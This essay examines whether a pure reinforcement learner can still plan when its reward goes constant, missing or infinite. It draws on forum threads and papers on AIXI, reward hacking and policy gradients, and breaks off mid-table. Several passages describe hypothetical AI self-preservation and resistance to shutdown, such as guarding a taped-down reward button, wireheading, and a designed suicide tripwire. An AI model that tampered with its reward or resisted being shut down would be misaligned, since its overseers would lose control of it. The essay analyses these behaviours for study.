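# Pure reinforcement learning as a model of general intelligence, and whether an agent can plan without reward

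## The dispute and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which agents learn by trial and error. An agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Programs have learned to play backgammon, Go and many Atari games this way. Some people also treat the method as a model of general intelligence, including human intelligence.

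One argument against that view starts from the definition of a pure reinforcement learner as an agent whose only source of preferences is the reward. If the reward disappears or stays constant, such an agent has no basis for preferring one future to another. Planning means choosing among predicted futures, so the agent can no longer plan, and pure reinforcement learning cannot be a full account of general intelligence. The usual reply is that planning needs a ranking of outcomes, but an agent may keep that ranking somewhere other than the reward. The two sides often mean different things by "reward", "value", "planning" and "gradient".

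### A robot and two doors

A robot collects dirty cups in an office building. Each morning it starts at a junction with two doors. The left door leads straight into a kitchen with two cups in it. The right door leads into an empty hallway that leads to a canteen with five cups. A camera above the robot's tray counts the cups as they go in and sends the robot one point per cup. The run ends once the robot has cleared either the kitchen or the canteen.

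The robot is the agent. Everything outside its decision-making is the environment, including the rooms, the cups and even the camera. The robot observes its situation and picks an action, the environment returns a new situation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, describes the learner's job as matching actions to situations "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", a line quoted in the Alignment Forum essay *Reward is not the optimization target*.

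The word "reward" can mean the reward signal, which is the number that arrives at each step, or the reward function, which is the rule that computes that number from what happens (here, one point per cup). The forum essay *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?* reproduces a passage in which Holden Karnofsky describes reward as a signal that the system receives periodically from its environment. His description fits the reward signal but not the reward function. A robot that thinks ahead also needs a reward model, a learned estimate of the reward function, because its camera cannot count cups in a room the robot is only imagining.

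Reward is immediate. Stepping into the hallway pays nothing, though it is the right thing to do, and the notion that captures this is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones usually discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, turning left gives a return of 2, and turning right gives 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. A value function gives the expected return from a situation or an action. Reward and value can differ, as in the hallway, which has a reward of zero and a value of 5. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Values depend on the policy, so the junction has a value of only 2 for a robot that always turns left.

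There are two broad ways to arrive at a good policy. A model-free robot tries both doors many times and keeps a running estimate for each, or else adjusts its policy directly, and it never predicts what lies behind a door. A model-based robot has a model of where each action leads, and combines it with a reward model to score each route before it moves. Choosing actions by comparing their predicted consequences in this way is called planning. If a caretaker moves the five canteen cups into the kitchen while the robot watches, the model-based robot can rescore the routes and turn left at once. The model-free robot keeps turning right until it has found no cups on enough mornings to bring its estimate for the right door below 2.

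"Gradient" also has two uses. The planning gradient is the difference in predicted reward between a plan and its alternatives, which the agent uses to choose a plan. At the junction it is 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 discounted points in favour of the right door. The learning gradient is the direction in which reward changes the agent's parameters during training. For example, a morning with five cups makes the robot a little more likely to turn right next time. A robot whose training has finished has no learning gradient but can still have a working planning gradient. A reward is flat if it stays the same whatever the agent does.

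Wireheading means raising one's reward by acting on the reward mechanism instead of on what it was meant to measure. The robot could hold a photograph of cups under the camera, or edit the count in software.

### Two meanings of "pure"

Andrey Kurenkov used "pure" in a narrower sense in The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* (2018). He meant learning from scratch, where the agent initially knows only which actions are possible and learns only from reward. He compares this to playing an unfamiliar board game with a friend who explains the legal moves but not the aim or the scoring, so that you lose thousands of games before you manage a win. DeepMind's original Go program, AlphaGo, was not pure in this sense because it also learned by supervised training. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from self-play and reward. In a footnote, Kurenkov extends the term to model-based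 agents that learn only from the reward signal.

Kurenkov objects mostly to the amount of training required. AlphaGo Zero needed a day and thousands of lifetimes' worth of games to reach a skill rating that, he says, the weakest human manages easily. This has little bearing on whether an agent can plan without reward, because the novice in his story has a working score throughout and is merely slow to use it.

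An agent can be a pure reinforcement learner in one sense but not the other. The cup robot would no longer learn from scratch if it were given a floor plan and recordings of a human cleaner, but it would still be a pure reinforcement learner in the sense that matters for planning if it ranked rooms only by points. Another agent might learn everything from scratch by reward and end up pursuing aims that it no longer checks against the reward. Large language models do not fit the narrower sense, because they are trained on human text before reinforcement learning begins.

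### "No reward gradient, no planning"

The argument about planning goes back at least to an exchange on LessWrong, a discussion forum where the risks of AI are a major topic. Hustad, in *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), reported that Google had confirmed the purchase on Sunday (26 January). A LessWrong thread about the purchase, *Google may be trying to take over the world*, was up by the early hours of Monday, when a comment elsewhere on the forum linked to it.

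A commenter in the thread described how a clever reinforcement learner might go wrong. Suppose people reward it by pressing a button. It eventually learns that the button press, not the human approval behind it, brings the reward. It then has a robotic arm or a foolish janitor tape the button down, and tries to stop anyone from removing the tape.

The commenter answered that this might hold for a taped button but not for more thorough tampering. An agent with a taped button still estimates future button presses, only with very large numbers. If its reward function instead returns MAXINT (programmers' name for the largest whole number a machine can store) for every input, the agent has no way to compare actions. To explain why an agent would do this to itself, the commenter added that the more thorough tampering is also more rewarding from the agent's point of view.

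Tape changes the signal, while the MAXINT edit changes the rule. With only the tape, a future in which someone peels it off still scores worse than one in which nobody does, so the agent has a reason to guard it. After the MAXINT edit, a future without the tape scores the same as every other.

The other party suggested that the trouble came from the agent's lack of a self-model. An agent that does not represent itself as an object in the world may see nothing wrong with dropping an anvil on its own head. The reply was that a self-model might help before the edit but could do nothing after it. The reward function, on this account, is not one component of a reinforcement learner's planning system but the whole of it: "No reward gradient, no planning." (As a precedent the commenter offered hearsay about EURISKO, an early program that could modify itself.)

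The wording overstates the case, because the cup robot loses less than its whole planning system. After the edit, it still has its map and can work out that the right door leads to the hallway and the hallway to the canteen. But every route now ends in the same score, so the robot can't choose between routes by comparing them.

The other party drew two conclusions. The first was that rogue reinforcement learners would be dangerous, but stupid enough that people could kill them with the agents' own consent. The second was that natural selection would quickly remove pure reinforcement learners because they fall into self-destructive bliss, which would explain why more complicated systems of values evolved.

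The commenter who coined the slogan did not accept the evolutionary explanation as it stood. An animal can only ruin itself this way if it can gain access to its own reward system, and most natural agents are not good at that. The commenter thought several other facts better explained why people are not pure reinforcement learners, including the layers of reflex and partial reflex beneath deliberate choice, the existence of more than one reward channel, and people's limited ability to anticipate future rewards. The commenter concluded that even these protections can fail, as they do in heroin addiction.

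### Infinite reward and the wish to survive

The subject came up again in 2015, in the comments on *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an article by the LessWrong user jacob_cannell. The article argues that very little of the human mind is innate apart from the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits, and that the rest is learned. One commenter went further and held that human intelligence emerges from a strong general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm, and that thinking itself is a learned behaviour like speech. If that is right, an argument that pure reinforcement learners cannot plan once their reward goes flat would also apply to people.

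The exchange on planning began with the claim that reinforcement learning implies self-preservation, since a dead agent collects no more reward. By the same reasoning, an agent could also copy itself, destroy possible threats and hoard energy. A commenter called eli_sennesh replied that the agent might instead wire its reward signal to the maximum, which would reduce its planning gradient to zero and cripple any planner that relies on one. But eli_sennesh also granted that some planning algorithms are tied more closely to states of the world and need no reward gradient. The 2014 slogan did not include this qualification.

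The opponent still held that even an agent with its reward set to plus infinity would probably take time into account, and would therefore want to go on existing. Another participant asked whether this was a mathematical argument or a verbal one, and pointed out that if the reward function returns infinity for every possible plan, the agent is indifferent among all plans, including those in which it dies, so its behaviour is unspecified. Infinite reward leads to an interest in survival only if some other part of the agent, which the tampering did not reach, still prefers more time to less. An agent thorough enough to rewrite its reward would have little reason to leave that part alone. One reply cited a formal paper in which agents that can rewrite their inputs, but not the rest of their machinery, do come to aim at survival.

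A separate branch of the 2014 thread had already discussed part of this. An agent that adds up reward over time must keep track of time, and whatever it uses to do so is another thing it can tamper with. Once the agent has bypassed its clock, it gains nothing by protecting its future self. This led one participant to call rogue reinforcement learners "dead easy to kill".

### What the two threads mix together

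These are short forum comments. Nobody in either exchange defines an agent precisely, proves anything about it or runs an experiment. What they do offer is an early and blunt statement of both positions, along with a fair sample of the ways in which people talk past each other. At least six questions are in play:

- Does planning need a ranking of outcomes? Both threads mostly take it for granted that it does.
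- Does the ranking have to come from the reward? For a pure reinforcement learner it does, by definition, so the slogan is close to a tautology about such agents. Whether any capable agent is built that way is a real question.
- What has changed: the signal, the function or the agent's own reward model? A commenter in the 2014 thread pointed out that an agent which tries out actions on a world model must build a model of the reward, and that this model then decides which action it takes. Jamming the signal need not touch it, at least at first.
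- Would an agent tamper with its own reward, given the chance? The same thread contains a flat denial that the reward signal is what a trained mind values, on the ground that people pursue values which reward once instilled in them. *Reward is not the optimization target* offers a usable test: a "reward optimizer" reliably takes reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. For the cup robot, that means preferring a photograph of five cups under the camera to five real cups with the lens covered.
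- What would the agent do afterwards? It might stop, act at random, carry on from habit or defend itself, and indifference between plans does not say which.
- What does any of this imply about people? It depends on what, if anything, plays the part of the reward function in a human being, which de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, still treats as an open question.

### Four ways for a reward to fail

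Talk of an agent "without reward" also covers four different faults, and the consequences for planning are not the same.

The reward may be missing, as when someone cuts the cable between the camera and the robot and no number arrives. A missing reward is different from a reward of zero, although a badly written program may treat them the same. The robot has no new rewards to learn from, but it can keep planning if it has a reward model that still values the canteen at five and the kitchen at two.

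The reward may be constant, as when the counter jams and reads 100 whatever the robot does. If the planner uses the jammed rule directly, cups and no cups immediately score the same. If it uses a learned reward model, the old ranking lasts until further training on the jammed signal erases it. Whether the planner loses every preference depends on details such as whether some plans run longer and so receive the constant reward more often.

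A reward of MAXINT is very large but finite, so receiving it twice gives a larger total than receiving it once, provided the program can store the sum. If the reward is infinite, returns cannot be ranked by subtraction, because infinity minus infinity is undefined (standard computer arithmetic gives "not a number"). This difference affects the argument about survival, for example, but the comments move from the largest integer to infinity as though the two were interchangeable.

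Finally, the reward may be wrong. If the camera misidentifies saucers as cups, the robot's planning still works, so it becomes very good at collecting saucers. The taped button is another example, because the agent has a false measure of success and every reason to plan around it. Wireheading becomes a case of constant reward only if the agent also changes the reward rule so that every outcome earns the same reward.

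A reward that differs from what the designer wants can sometimes help, however. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* refers to earlier experiments in which a well-chosen reward function recovered some of the performance that agents lost to limits such as a short planning depth. The best reward for such an agent often differed from the designer's objective. If the cup robot can look only one step ahead, it sees two cups to the left and nothing to the right. Three points for entering the hallway will get it to the canteen, even though those points don't correspond to any cups.

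## What a constant reward does to the ranking of plans

"No reward gradient, no planning" squeezes an argument into five words. Written out, it has four premises:

1. Planning means choosing between courses of action by comparing their predicted outcomes.
2. A pure reinforcement learner compares outcomes by their predicted return and by nothing else.
3. If the reward is constant, every plan has the same predicted return.
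4. An agent whose plans all have the same predicted return cannot plan.

If all four premises are true, a pure reinforcement learner with a constant reward can't plan. Premises 1 and 2 are close to definitions, though a route finder that works from a destination also fits premise 1 and may rank routes without any reward. Premise 3 is a mathematical claim whose truth depends on how long the agent expects to keep collecting reward. Whether premise 4 is true depends on what counts as planning. The word "gradient" adds a requirement that isn't in any of the four premises.

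### Why every plan gets the same score

Suppose the cup robot's counter jams and sends c points at every step, and the robot works for ever instead of stopping when it has cleared a room. Write G for the return from any plan. The plan pays c now, and from the next step onwards it pays the same endless stream again, which is worth γG today. So G = c + γG, which gives

G = c/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and c = 1, the return is 10 whether the agent heads for the canteen, heads for the kitchen or turns in circles at the junction. If the counter jams at 100, all three plans return 1,000.

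Plans still tie when it is uncertain where actions lead. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) calculates a policy's value by multiplying the reward for each combination of situation and action by the expected discounted number of times the policy visits it, then adding up the results. A robot that stays in the kitchen and a robot that roams the hallway spread their visits differently, but each robot's discounted visits total 1/(1 − γ), because every step is a visit to some combination. If the reward is always c, both policies therefore have a value of c/(1 − γ).

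The size of c makes no difference either. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change which policies are optimal, as *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) points out. A constant reward therefore has the same optimal policies as a reward of zero. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), a bound that appears in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). An agent that sets its own reward permanently to 1 gives every plan this maximum value, which helps it choose between plans no more than if every plan had a value of zero.

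Ties like this are mathematically rare. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that, for almost all reward functions, no two courses of action tie if each would be the best choice under some reward function. "Almost all" means that a reward function picked at random has zero probability of being an exception. But the constant reward produced by a jammed counter, or by an agent that sets its reward to MAXINT, isn't picked at random, and it is one of the exceptions.

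A reward can also vary from step to step and still leave every plan tied. Suppose the robot can move between an office and a storeroom, with γ = 0.9. The reward is 0 for staying in the office, 9 for moving to the storeroom, −1 for each step it stays there, and −10 for moving back. If the robot stays in the office for ever, its return is 0. If it moves to the storeroom and stays, it gains 9 and then loses 1 at every later step. Those losses have a discounted total of 9, so the return is again 0. Moving back and forth also gives a return of 0, because each loss of 10 comes one step after a gain of 9 and is discounted to 9.

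The trick is to give each place a height, Φ (here 0 for the office and 10 for the storeroom), and to pay γΦ(new place) − Φ(old place) for each move. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, proved that, with discounting and bounded rewards, all endless paths from the same starting point have equal returns exactly when the reward has this form. The constant reward is the special case in which every place has the same height, −c/(1 − γ). Jenner and colleagues call such a reward the gradient of Φ. So here is a reward that is literally a gradient and gives a far-sighted planner nothing to choose by. (A robot that looked only one step ahead would see 9 points next door and go.)

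Giving some policies equal value can force others to have that value too. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) shows this in a small environment with only four deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same situation. Any reward function that gives three of them equal value must give the fourth the same value. Someone who meant to make a robot indifferent between most of its options could therefore make it indifferent between all of them.

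### What an indifferent agent does

A typical planner scores its options and returns the one with the highest score. If they all tie, its tie-breaking rule still picks one, perhaps the first on the list or one at random. If the rule picks the first and "left" comes first, the robot goes left every morning, and a caretaker might conclude that it likes the kitchen. Watching the robot wouldn't show whether the caretaker was right, because a reward for going through left-hand doors would produce the same behaviour. More generally, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* includes a proof that any policy, in any environment, is optimal under some reward function.

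The robot's apparent competence depends on how often it replans. If it picks a whole route at random and sticks to it, it may walk to the canteen and collect all five cups without a mistake. If it picks a new route at every step, it will probably dither around the junction. In both cases its map is intact and only the comparison of routes is missing. Premise 4 therefore holds if planning means choosing by comparison, as in premise 1, but fails if planning means predicting what will happen or carrying out a long sequence of actions.

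### When some plans last longer than others

The result c/(1 − γ) assumes that the reward never stops, but the original cup robot's run ends once it has cleared a room. With the counter stuck at 100, the kitchen takes one step and gives a return of 100, while the canteen takes two steps and gives 100 + 0.9 × 100 = 190. The robot goes to the canteen, which is the right choice, but it does so because the run is longer and not because of the cups. If the counter sticks at −1, the returns are −1 for the kitchen and −1.9 for the canteen, so the robot goes to the kitchen.

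Destruction ends the stream of reward in the same way. Suppose an agent survives each step with probability p, and that once destroyed it receives zero for ever. It gets c now, and with probability p it is still there at the next step, facing the same prospects. So G = c + γpG, and the plan is worth

G = c/(1 − γp).

The danger works like a heavier discount. Suppose the robot can patrol either a quiet corridor, with p = 0.99, or a landing beside an open lift shaft, with p = 0.9. With γ = 0.9, the three kinds of constant reward give these values:

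| Reward per step | Corridor (p = 0.99) | Landing (p = 0.9) | The robot chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.17 | 5.26 | the corridor |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | either |
| −1 | −9.17 | −5.26 | the landing |

An agent with a constant reward can still rank plans if it can lose that reward. If the reward is positive, the agent ranks plans only by how long it will survive, so two equally dangerous plans tie, whatever else happens in them. This fits the formal result about survival cited in the 2015 thread.

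*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) reports that giving an agent 1 point for every step it is alive and 0 on death is enough for a high score in some Atari games. In Breakout, for example, the player knocks out bricks with a ball and must not let the ball past the bat. Longer games mean more bricks, so an agent that tries only to keep the game going also scores well. The researchers wanted to know what curiosity could achieve without any score, so they removed the end-of-game signal because it revealed information about the real reward. An agent rewarded for staying alive in these games learns by trial and error instead of planning, but the same point about ranking applies. The reward still favours some behaviour over other behaviour, even though it never varies while the agent is alive.

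### Why the sign of the reward matters

The calculation assumes that destruction is worth zero. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) showed that for AIXI this value follows from the mathematics. AIXI is an idealised reinforcement learner that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and takes the action with the highest expected return. No computer could run it, but theorists use it as a model of general intelligence.

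Some of the programs AIXI uses as hypotheses stop making predictions, and no algorithm can filter out all of them. As a result, the probabilities AIXI gives to everything it might perceive next can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If the probabilities add up to 0.9, the agent estimates a 0.1 chance that it will perceive nothing more and take no further action. They proved that AIXI assigns every policy exactly the value it would have if death were a state the agent could never leave, with zero reward at every step. This is because AIXI's sum of expected rewards includes nothing after death, and adding zeros doesn't change the sum.

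They derived two results from this about a version of the agent that already knows its true environment. If rewards are bounded and never negative, the agent will not take an action that leads to certain immediate death, because death is worth 0 and some other action is worth more. If all rewards are negative, every way of staying alive is worth less than 0, so the agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Shifting the range of rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best.

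This is surprising because adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change behaviour. It does here because the agent receives the constant only while it is alive, and the value of death stays at zero. Martin and colleagues also assume that at least one available action has a value other than zero. They set aside the other cases, including a reward stuck at zero, because they see no interesting decision in them.

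The two theorems cover certain death and don't imply that an agent with positive rewards will avoid every risk. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The dangerous one gives a reward of 2 half the time and otherwise kills the agent, which then gets nothing. If each step's reward counts half as much as the one before, always playing safe has a value of 1 and always taking the risk has a value of 2/3, so the agent plays safe. It would take the risk if the dangerous action's reward were more than 3. An agent with a constant reward can't get a larger reward by taking a risk, so even a tiny difference in danger determines which plan it ranks higher.

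Whether people could kill a self-tampering reinforcement learner with its own consent, as suggested in the 2014 thread, depends on how the agent values futures in which it no longer exists. If it counts them as zero, it has strong reason to resist, because MAXINT is positive. If its edited reward function returns MAXINT for all imagined futures, including those, it has no reason to resist or to help. It would want to die only if it had set its reward to a negative number, which is hard to imagine any reward maximiser doing.

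A designer could choose negative rewards on purpose, though. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest this as a tripwire, because an agent that became competent enough to be dangerous would also be able to destroy itself, and would do so. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is also a safety risk.

Even where a constant positive reward makes an agent avoid danger, the effect may not last. Martin and colleagues proved that when AIXI survives a risky step, it shifts some of its belief towards the hypothesis that the step was safe. Only its own death would be evidence of danger, and it can't learn from that. In the long run, its estimate of the danger on the path it follows falls to zero. For the robot on the landing, the estimated p would rise from 0.9 towards 1 and the value of staying there from 5.26 towards 10, until the landing and the corridor tie again. But the agent may go on believing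 in dangers it has never faced. If it has always kept away from a cliff, it has no evidence that jumping is safe.

The missing probability may not stand for death. Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that it does, and think it just as natural to treat it as ignorance about what comes next, since a hypothesis that stops making predictions hasn't predicted anything, including death. Hutter co-wrote both papers. This doubt about how to interpret AIXI doesn't affect the formula c/(1 − γp), which requires only that the agent can stop receiving reward and counts the missing reward as zero.

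### Infinite reward

None of this applies to an infinite reward. The theorems about death assume bounded rewards, and c/(1 − γp) is infinite whenever c is. Patrolling the corridor, patrolling the landing, and any plan with a one-in-a-million chance of a single further reward all tie, because each has an infinite expected return. An action that was certain to destroy the agent before the next reward arrived would have a return of zero, so the agent would still avoid it. But it would be indifferent to any lesser danger, which is much weaker than the general drive to go on existing that one side claimed in the 2015 thread.

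Finite rewards can also add up to an infinite total if the agent doesn't discount. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* mentions in a footnote that a constant shift in reward makes the value function diverge without discounting. A robot that gets 1 point per step forever has an infinite return on every perfectly safe plan. Dangerous plans have finite returns. With γ = 1, the formula becomes 1/(1 − p), which is 100 for the corridor and 10 for the landing. So an undiscounted agent can compare two dangerous plans, but it can't choose between two perfectly safe ones.

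In principle the survival formula applies when the constant reward is MAXINT. But on many machines, adding MAXINT to itself wraps round to −2, so a plan that collected the reward twice would score lower than one that collected it once.

### A ranking without a slope

So far, "gradient" has meant any difference in predicted return between plans. The 2015 thread also contains a narrower explanation, in which the agent compares its plan with nearby alternatives and moves toward more reward. A planner can work without the slope that this method requires.

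A robot starts in cell 1 of a ten-cell corridor and can move left or right (moving left from cell 1 leaves it in place). It gets 1 point for entering cell 10 and nothing anywhere else. A plan is a list of nine moves, so there are 2⁹ = 512 plans. Only the plan with nine moves to the right earns the point. With a discount factor of 0.9 per move, that plan is worth 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, at the start, and the other 511 plans are worth 0.

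The robot could use a planner that starts from some plan, tries changing one move at a time, and keeps any change that raises the score. If the starting plan contains two or more moves to the left, as 502 of the 512 plans do, every such change still scores 0 and the planner gets stuck. A planner that scores all 512 plans finds the best one. The two planners have the same reward function and the same map, and differ only in how they search.

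The computation needed for exhaustive search grows quickly, and with twenty cells there are more than half a million plans. Working backwards from the reward takes far less computation: being in cell 9 is worth 1, so cell 8 is worth 0.9, cell 7 is worth 0.81, and so on down to 0.43 for cell 1. From a single rewarded cell, the planner has computed values that rise all the way along the corridor, which the reward itself does not.

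Some planners need the slope. *Model-Based Planning with Discrete and Continuous Actions* (Henaff, Whitney and LeCun, 2017) plans by backpropagation. The program calculates how a small change in each action would alter the predicted outcome, then uses this gradient to adjust the whole plan, whereas the learning gradient changes the agent's parameters. A choice such as left or right can't be changed slightly, so the paper replaces it with a blend of the available actions. On a flat stretch, a method like this has no direction in which to adjust the plan. Planners that don't need a slope commonly generate many candidate plans, keep the best and generate more like them.

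Wulur, Weber and Wermter (2021), in *Planning-integrated Policy for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Sparse-reward Environments*, built a planner of the second sort. It starts with 50 random plans and runs each through a learned model of the world. It scores each plan by adding up the estimated values of the situations the plan passes through, using a value function that the agent learns from the rewards it finds. Each plan then shifts towards the best version of itself so far and towards the best plan in its neighbourhood. This technique, particle swarm optimisation, doesn't calculate a slope. The agent carries out the first action of the highest-scoring plan and then plans again. Even if the values around the agent are flat, one of the 50 plans may reach a place where they aren't, and the others can follow it.

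They tested it on a pendulum with a motor too weak to push it straight up. The agent has to swing the pendulum back and forth to build momentum, and the reward starts only once it has held the pendulum almost upright and nearly still for five steps. The two comparison agents, CACLA and TD3, don't plan, and they explore by adding random noise to their actions. After training, neither earned any reward when the pendulum started in the lower half of the circle, while the planning agent learned to swing it up and balance it. A good swing sometimes has to begin in the wrong direction, through positions with low values, so an agent can be misled by differences in value as well as have none to follow. Looking five steps ahead lets the planner find better positions beyond the low-valued ones.

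The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of planning without a slope, because neither rival used a planner, and Wulur and colleagues say that gradient descent could have replaced the swarm. The planning agent also had a world model, trained beforehand on random exploration, and in a simpler navigation task it took 10 hours to train, while the other two agents took 1 hour and half an hour. The experiment does show that a working planner can get across regions where the reward is flat. But Wulur and colleagues note that at the start of training the value function contains no information about reward, so improving the plans is pointless and the agent in effect chooses them at random. A constant reward makes the agent indifferent between plans in the same way, but here the indifference ends when the agent finds its first reward.

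A defensible version of the slogan would be that planning requires a difference between outcomes. The planner must score at least one plan within its reach above another, and its search must be able to find the better one. The score does not need to change at every point between the two plans. For a pure reinforcement learner, the difference must come from how much reward a plan brings or how long the reward lasts.

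## Where reward enters an agent, and what remains when it is cut off

A constant reward makes an agent's plans score equally only if the agent uses that reward to score them, which depends on its design. The 2014 commenter held that the reward function is the planning system, which would mean that any reinforcement learner loses its preferences as soon as its reward function fails. One way to check this is to take each common design, hold the reward constant or cut it off, and work out which choices the agent can still make. The answer also depends on whether the agent is still learning. An agent is frozen if its parameters no longer change, which is usually the case once its developer has trained and deployed it.

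### A table of learned values

Q-learning is one of the standard model-free methods. The agent keeps a table with a number, Q, for each action in each situation. The number estimates the return from taking that action and choosing well afterwards. After every step, the agent adjusts the entry for the action it has just taken:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next situation − old Q)

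The learning rate α determines how far each experience moves the entry. Reward appears only in this formula. The agent chooses the action with the largest number in the row for its current situation, apart from a few random choices made to explore.

Suppose the cup robot has learned that a nearby shelf holds one cup. Clearing the shelf ends the run, so no later reward adds to the table entry, which is 1. If someone cuts the camera cable and the program skips the update whenever no reward number arrives, the entry is still 1 after 20 more tries. If the counter instead sticks at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, the entry shrinks by a tenth with each try and is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, after 20 tries. A program that records a missing number as zero produces the same decay. If the table is frozen, the entry stays at 1 in all these cases.

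Suppose there is also a second shelf, which has a cup on it every other morning and so has an entry of 0.5. With the counter stuck at 0, the robot keeps going to the first shelf until its entry falls to 0.48, which takes seven tries. Then it tries the second shelf, whose entry drops to 0.45, and from there it alternates while both entries shrink towards zero. With the counter stuck at 100, one visit lifts the first shelf's entry from 1 to 10.9. A robot that always picks the shelf with the larger entry then keeps its old preference and never goes back to the second shelf. Both entries climb to 100 and tie only if the robot makes occasional random visits.

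A planner that uses the reward directly would treat a constant reward of 0 and a constant reward of 100 the same way in this example, because both shelves take equally long to clear. A learner would respond to them differently, because it compares each new reward with the reward it had learned to expect.

The Q-learning robot never predicts what an action will lead to, so it isn't planning and isn't a counterexample to the slogan. But a ranking of actions can outlast the reward that produced it.

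### Search with learned estimates

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that followed AlphaGo Zero, plans its moves in chess, shogi and Go by searching through possible continuations of the game. It can't follow them all to the end, so a neural network estimates who will win from each position the search reaches and suggests which moves to explore. In training, the program plays against itself and adjusts the network to predict the results of those games and the moves the search selected. The reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The program uses this reward in training, but the search uses it only when a continuation reaches a finished game, which the rules can score.

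AlphaZero with frozen weights plays just as well if nobody records its results. Breaking the scoring rule inside its search does more damage. If every finished game counted as a draw, the program would still head for positions that its network rates as winning. Near the end, however, it would avoid giving checkmate, because checkmate would score 0 and an unfinished game it was winning would score close to 1.

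If AlphaZero keeps training while every game counts as a draw, its network's value estimates drift towards 0 for all positions, and the search can no longer use them to tell moves apart. AlphaZero chooses which moves to examine using both their estimated values and the network's suggestions, then plays the move it has examined most. When the values are all equal, the choice depends on the suggestions. The program therefore still favours the moves it learned to favour earlier rather than playing at random, at least until the random noise it adds to the suggestions during training has weakened those preferences.

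MuZero, a later DeepMind program, isn't given the rules of its games. It learns a model that predicts the reward for each simulated step and the value of the situation at the end, and its search adds these predictions together. MuZero doesn't use the actual reward when choosing a move, so with its weights frozen it would plan the same way even if the reward signal were jammed or absent.

### Imagined reward

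MuZero's reward predictions are a reward model, and one commenter in the 2014 thread thought such a model would pick the agent's action. The commenter expected that an agent learning to get a human to press a button would form a model of what the human values, then use it to score imagined actions. The other participant in the exchange agreed that the part about the reward model was correct for reinforcement learners.

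Suppose the cup robot's reward model predicts 5 points for the canteen and 2 for the kitchen, and the counter then sticks at 0. If the model is frozen, the robot keeps choosing the canteen indefinitely. If the model is still learning, at a rate of 0.1, its estimate for the canteen shrinks by a tenth each morning. After eight mornings, the value of the canteen route has fallen from 4.5 to 1.94. The kitchen's estimate is still 2, because the robot hasn't been there since the counter jammed, so the robot switches to the kitchen even though the canteen still has more cups. With a neural network, the kitchen's estimate might change too, since training on one room can change the predictions for others.

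An agent with a working reward model but no reward signal loses the ability to learn that anything new is worth having. If the office replaces its cups with glasses, the robot can see the glasses and plan a route to them, but without a reward signal it cannot learn whether they are worth having.

The slogan is right for some planners, those that have no learned reward model and apply the reward rule itself to each imagined step. Cutting the camera cable does not harm their planning, but the MAXINT edit immediately leaves them unable to rank plans of equal length.

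De Font Reaulx points out that in the standard mathematical description of reinforcement learning, the agent both learns from reward and aims for it. The designs above show how far an engineer can separate these two roles. De Font Reaulx also describes an alternative in which a reward signal is only an observation of some underlying value that the agent is trying to estimate. For such an agent, a jammed counter would be a faulty instrument, which the agent might learn to ignore.

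### Adjusting the policy directly

Policy-gradient methods can change the policy without estimating the value of anything. In the simplest version, REINFORCE, the program samples an action, then changes the parameters to make that action more likely, in proportion to the reward that followed.

Say the robot turns right with probability 0.8, and a single parameter controls this probability. For a reward of c, the rule pushes the parameter up by 0.2c (times the learning rate) after a right turn, and down by 0.8c after a left turn. The unlikely action gets the bigger push. If c is the same for both doors, the average push is

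0.8 × 0.2c − 0.2 × 0.8c = 0.

A constant reward pushes the policy in no particular direction on average, but the individual pushes still happen, and they are a hundred times larger for a reward of 100 than for a reward of 1. A run of luck can bring the policy close to always choosing the same door, and it may get stuck there. A reward of exactly 0 produces no pushes, and neither does a missing signal if the program handles it properly. Many versions of the algorithm first subtract the reward the agent expected, so a constant reward stops having any effect once the agent has learned to expect it.

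Group-relative training, which DeepSeek and others have used to improve the reasoning of language models, includes this subtraction. The program asks the model the same question several times, scores the answers, and subtracts the group's average from each score. Suppose the model gives eight answers to a maths problem and two are right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. The usual formula then divides each difference by the standard deviation, here 0.43, which gives each right answer a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training with these weights makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

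If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every difference is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so programs add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero. The group then contributes no update from reward, though other terms in the training formula, such as a penalty for moving too far from the original model, may still change the parameters a little. Random scores can produce an update from reward because they differ within a group.

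By the time the eight answers receive equal scores, the model has already written them. In doing so, it may have laid out a strategy, followed it for several pages, and found and corrected a mistake. Equal scores make the learning gradient zero, so the model's ability to plan, whatever that amounts to, is unchanged, and it will approach the next question as it approached this one.

The table compares these designs. If the signal is missing and the program skips the update, a learning agent behaves like a frozen one.

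| Agent | Where reward enters | Frozen, faulty signal | Still learning, constant reward | Still learning, wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
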